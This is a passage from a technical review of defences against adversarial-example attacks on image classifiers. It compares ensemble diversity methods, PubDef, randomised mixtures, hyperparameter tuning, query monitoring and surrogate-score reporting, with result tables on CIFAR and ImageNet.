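2. Perturb the dog slightly until one member of the ensemble represents it much like the truck.
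3. Train the other members to label the perturbed image "dog".

Each member thus learns to ignore patterns that mislead the others.

Both methods reduce transfer between members of the ensemble, but a real attacker's surrogate comes from outside it and may resemble several members at once. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this case by making adversarial examples with 11 attacks on 24 public models, half of them robust, and measuring each defence's accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations. The table gives the results in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

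| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 | – | – |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | 63.9 | 39.1 | – | – |
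| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

On CIFAR-10, neither of the diversity methods, DVERGE and TRS, did better than a single adversarially trained model. TRS did better on CIFAR-100, where DVERGE was hard to train. Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the resources to train either method on ImageNet.

The PubDef defence trains one model on PGD examples made in advance on three or four public models. These include a standard model, an adversarially trained one and one trained to withstand corrupted images. The defence also worked against surrogates and attacks that were not part of its training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst of all 264 combinations of surrogate and attack was only 1.7 points lower than under the worst combination used in training. On ImageNet, it was 7.6 points lower.

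This defence depended on public robust models. For CIFAR-10, the training set included examples made on a model adversarially trained in the l2 norm, and leaving that model out reduced accuracy under attack by 28.5%. Defenders can therefore train against a published robust model, even though attackers can also use it as a surrogate.

PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0% if the attacker obtains its weights. A determined attacker could also train a private surrogate unlike any of the public ones. The figures come from the method's inventors, who chose the 24 surrogates.

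### Mixed and randomised defences

A service might instead keep several defended models and choose among them at random. This helps if an adversarial example that fools one model usually fails on another. For example, if one attack always fools model A but never model B, and a second attack does the reverse, using each model half the time cuts either attack's success rate from 100% to 50%. Randomising does not help against an example that fools both models.

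A single model may do better than a random mixture of models, even when the models in the mixture have different weaknesses. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 models, each on adversarial examples from a different surrogate. When the defender picked among the four at random with the best probabilities, accuracy averaged 73.0% against an attacker who also chose the surrogate optimally. One model trained on examples from all four surrogates was between 90.4% and 96.3% accurate against attacks from each surrogate.

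Based on their experiments with purifiers, Wang and colleagues warn that random switching may fail altogether when the defences share weaknesses. Ordinary PGD examples made on the classifier alone succeeded against the eight purifiers 5.0% to 32.8% of the time, far less often than examples made through another diffusion purifier. If a service chose evenly among the eight, the examples made through that purifier would succeed 79.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% if it always used the best purifier.

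Wang and colleagues did not test a system that switches at random, and switching among different classifiers might work better than switching among purifiers that share a classifier. They recommend aiming for "vulnerability diversity", meaning defences that fail on different inputs. TRS and DVERGE have a similar goal, and their results suggest that it is hard to achieve.

Some defences combine a robust model with a standard one to recover the accuracy lost in adversarial training. The ensemble that Djilani and colleagues tested ranked second on the ImageNet leaderboard and resisted white-box AutoAttack slightly better than any other model in their study. But when the attacker used standard surrogates, seven black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much simpler adversarially trained models, perhaps because its standard component resembles those surrogates. The attacks' success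 rates were still low, but the ensemble was less resistant to them than its leaderboard rank suggested.

### Tuning against transfer and queries

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, looked for protection in ordinary training settings. They varied the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and three other settings. They then attacked the models with perturbations of up to 8/255, using a transfer attack built on ten standard surrogates at once and 500 queries of Square Attack.

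Settings that protected against one attack generally made the model more vulnerable to the other. The table shows percentage accuracy at a typical learning rate of 0.1 and at a much lower one. The ensemble has three networks, each trained on a separate part of the data.

| Model | Learning rate | Clean images | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
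| Single network, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 92 | 7 | 48 |
| Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| Single network, ImageNet | 0.1 | 69 | 11 | 34 |
| Single network, ImageNet | 0.002 | 56 | 21 | 23 |

Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to smoothness. Training the target with a lower learning rate makes its loss less smooth, so a smaller change can fool it, which helps an attacker who can search using queries. But the target's gradients also become less similar to those of a standard surrogate. The median cosine similarity fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, so a transferred perturbation was more likely to point in a direction that didn't help fool the target.

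They present the protection against transfer as a consequence of the upper bound from *TRS*. However, that bound allows more transfer to a less smooth target if gradient similarity stays the same. The benefit would therefore have to come from the drop in gradient similarity, which they measured, rather than from the loss of smoothness.

A defense can balance resistance to the two attacks. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for models that resisted both. The best ensemble of five networks trained on separate data was 62% accurate under the transfer attack, 44% under Square Attack and 87% on clean images. Across all the settings they had tried earlier, ensembles of this type averaged 43%, 39% and 86%.

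Adversarial training still protected better against both attacks. It raised the ensemble's accuracy by a further 7 points under transfer and 24 under queries, and a single network's by 18 and 38, while lowering clean accuracy by about one point. Tuning is therefore mainly attractive where adversarial training, which can take up to 40 hours of GPU time per model, requires too much compute. On ImageNet, even the gain against transfer was hard to justify, because accuracy under transfer rose by 10 points while clean accuracy fell by 13.

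A low learning rate may protect a target model by making its gradients unlike those of the surrogates. All ten surrogates in the transfer attack were standard models, so the study does not show whether a low learning rate also protects against robust surrogates.

### Query monitoring and rate limits

An operator can detect a query-based attack by looking for the long series of similar images it sends. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes three methods. One system compresses each query into a short code and compares it with other queries from the same account. Another, Blacklight, compares sets of fingerprints computed from the images. The third looks for a run of queries for which the model's two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, because many attacks search near the decision boundary.

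These methods also have weaknesses. Harmless images that resemble one another, such as successive stills from a security camera, may set off a false alarm. Some known attacks get past Blacklight. By the time the third method detects queries at the decision boundary, the attacker may already be close to success.

A rate limit cuts short the search for an adversarial example. It matters most against attacks that use no surrogate, since these often need hundreds of queries per image.

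Query monitoring and rate limits cannot stop a single transferred image, because it uses only one request and no similar queries precede it. They can help indirectly by making it harder for an attacker to test which surrogate works best or to train a new one on the target's outputs. To stop the image itself, a defender needs a more robust model or a detector that examines each image separately.

Defences against transfer attacks and query attacks can complement each other, as PubDef's results on CIFAR-10 show. PubDef alone kept only 8.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Sitawarin and colleagues then added random noise to every input, which hides the small changes in score that the attack relies on. With the stronger of two noise levels, PubDef kept 79.8% and the adversarially trained model 78.9%. The noise lowered PubDef's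 accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 88.9%.

### Reporting a model's value as a surrogate

Leaderboards rank models by how well they resist attack. Awad and colleagues propose that evaluations also report how well adversarial examples made on a model transfer to other models, because a model that protects its own users may put other systems at risk. Djilani and colleagues ask designers to study how their defences could help attackers. They found that designers had not done this for any of the top 20 ImageNet defences on RobustBench.

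There is a good case for testing defences with robust surrogates as well as standard ones. Most benchmarks use only standard surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much this restriction weakens an attacker. When attacker and defender both chose optimally, it lowered the target's error rate by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet.

Giving every published model a surrogate score is harder to justify because the score would depend on the perturbation budget and on whether the target is standard or robust. Awad and colleagues base their proposal on tests at 16/255, a budget at which damage to the image can inflate the success rate of untargeted attacks. A useful report would need to give separate figures for standard and robust targets at a stated budget.

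Such scores might also do little to show which defended model poses the greater risk, since the three defended surrogates that Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet differed little in their effect on defended targets. An attacker can change a model after downloading it, as the LGV attack does by retraining the surrogate, so a score for the original weights would not be an upper bound on what the attacker could achieve.

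Designers could also improve their scores without making anyone safer. The classifiers that Zou and colleagues trained would probably score well, because attackers have trouble making adversarial examples on them at all. But an attacker can use a different surrogate to attack other systems.

It is also unclear what a designer should do about a bad score. If the designer withheld the model, developers couldn't use it for protection and defenders couldn't train against it, but attackers could still use the many robust models already available.
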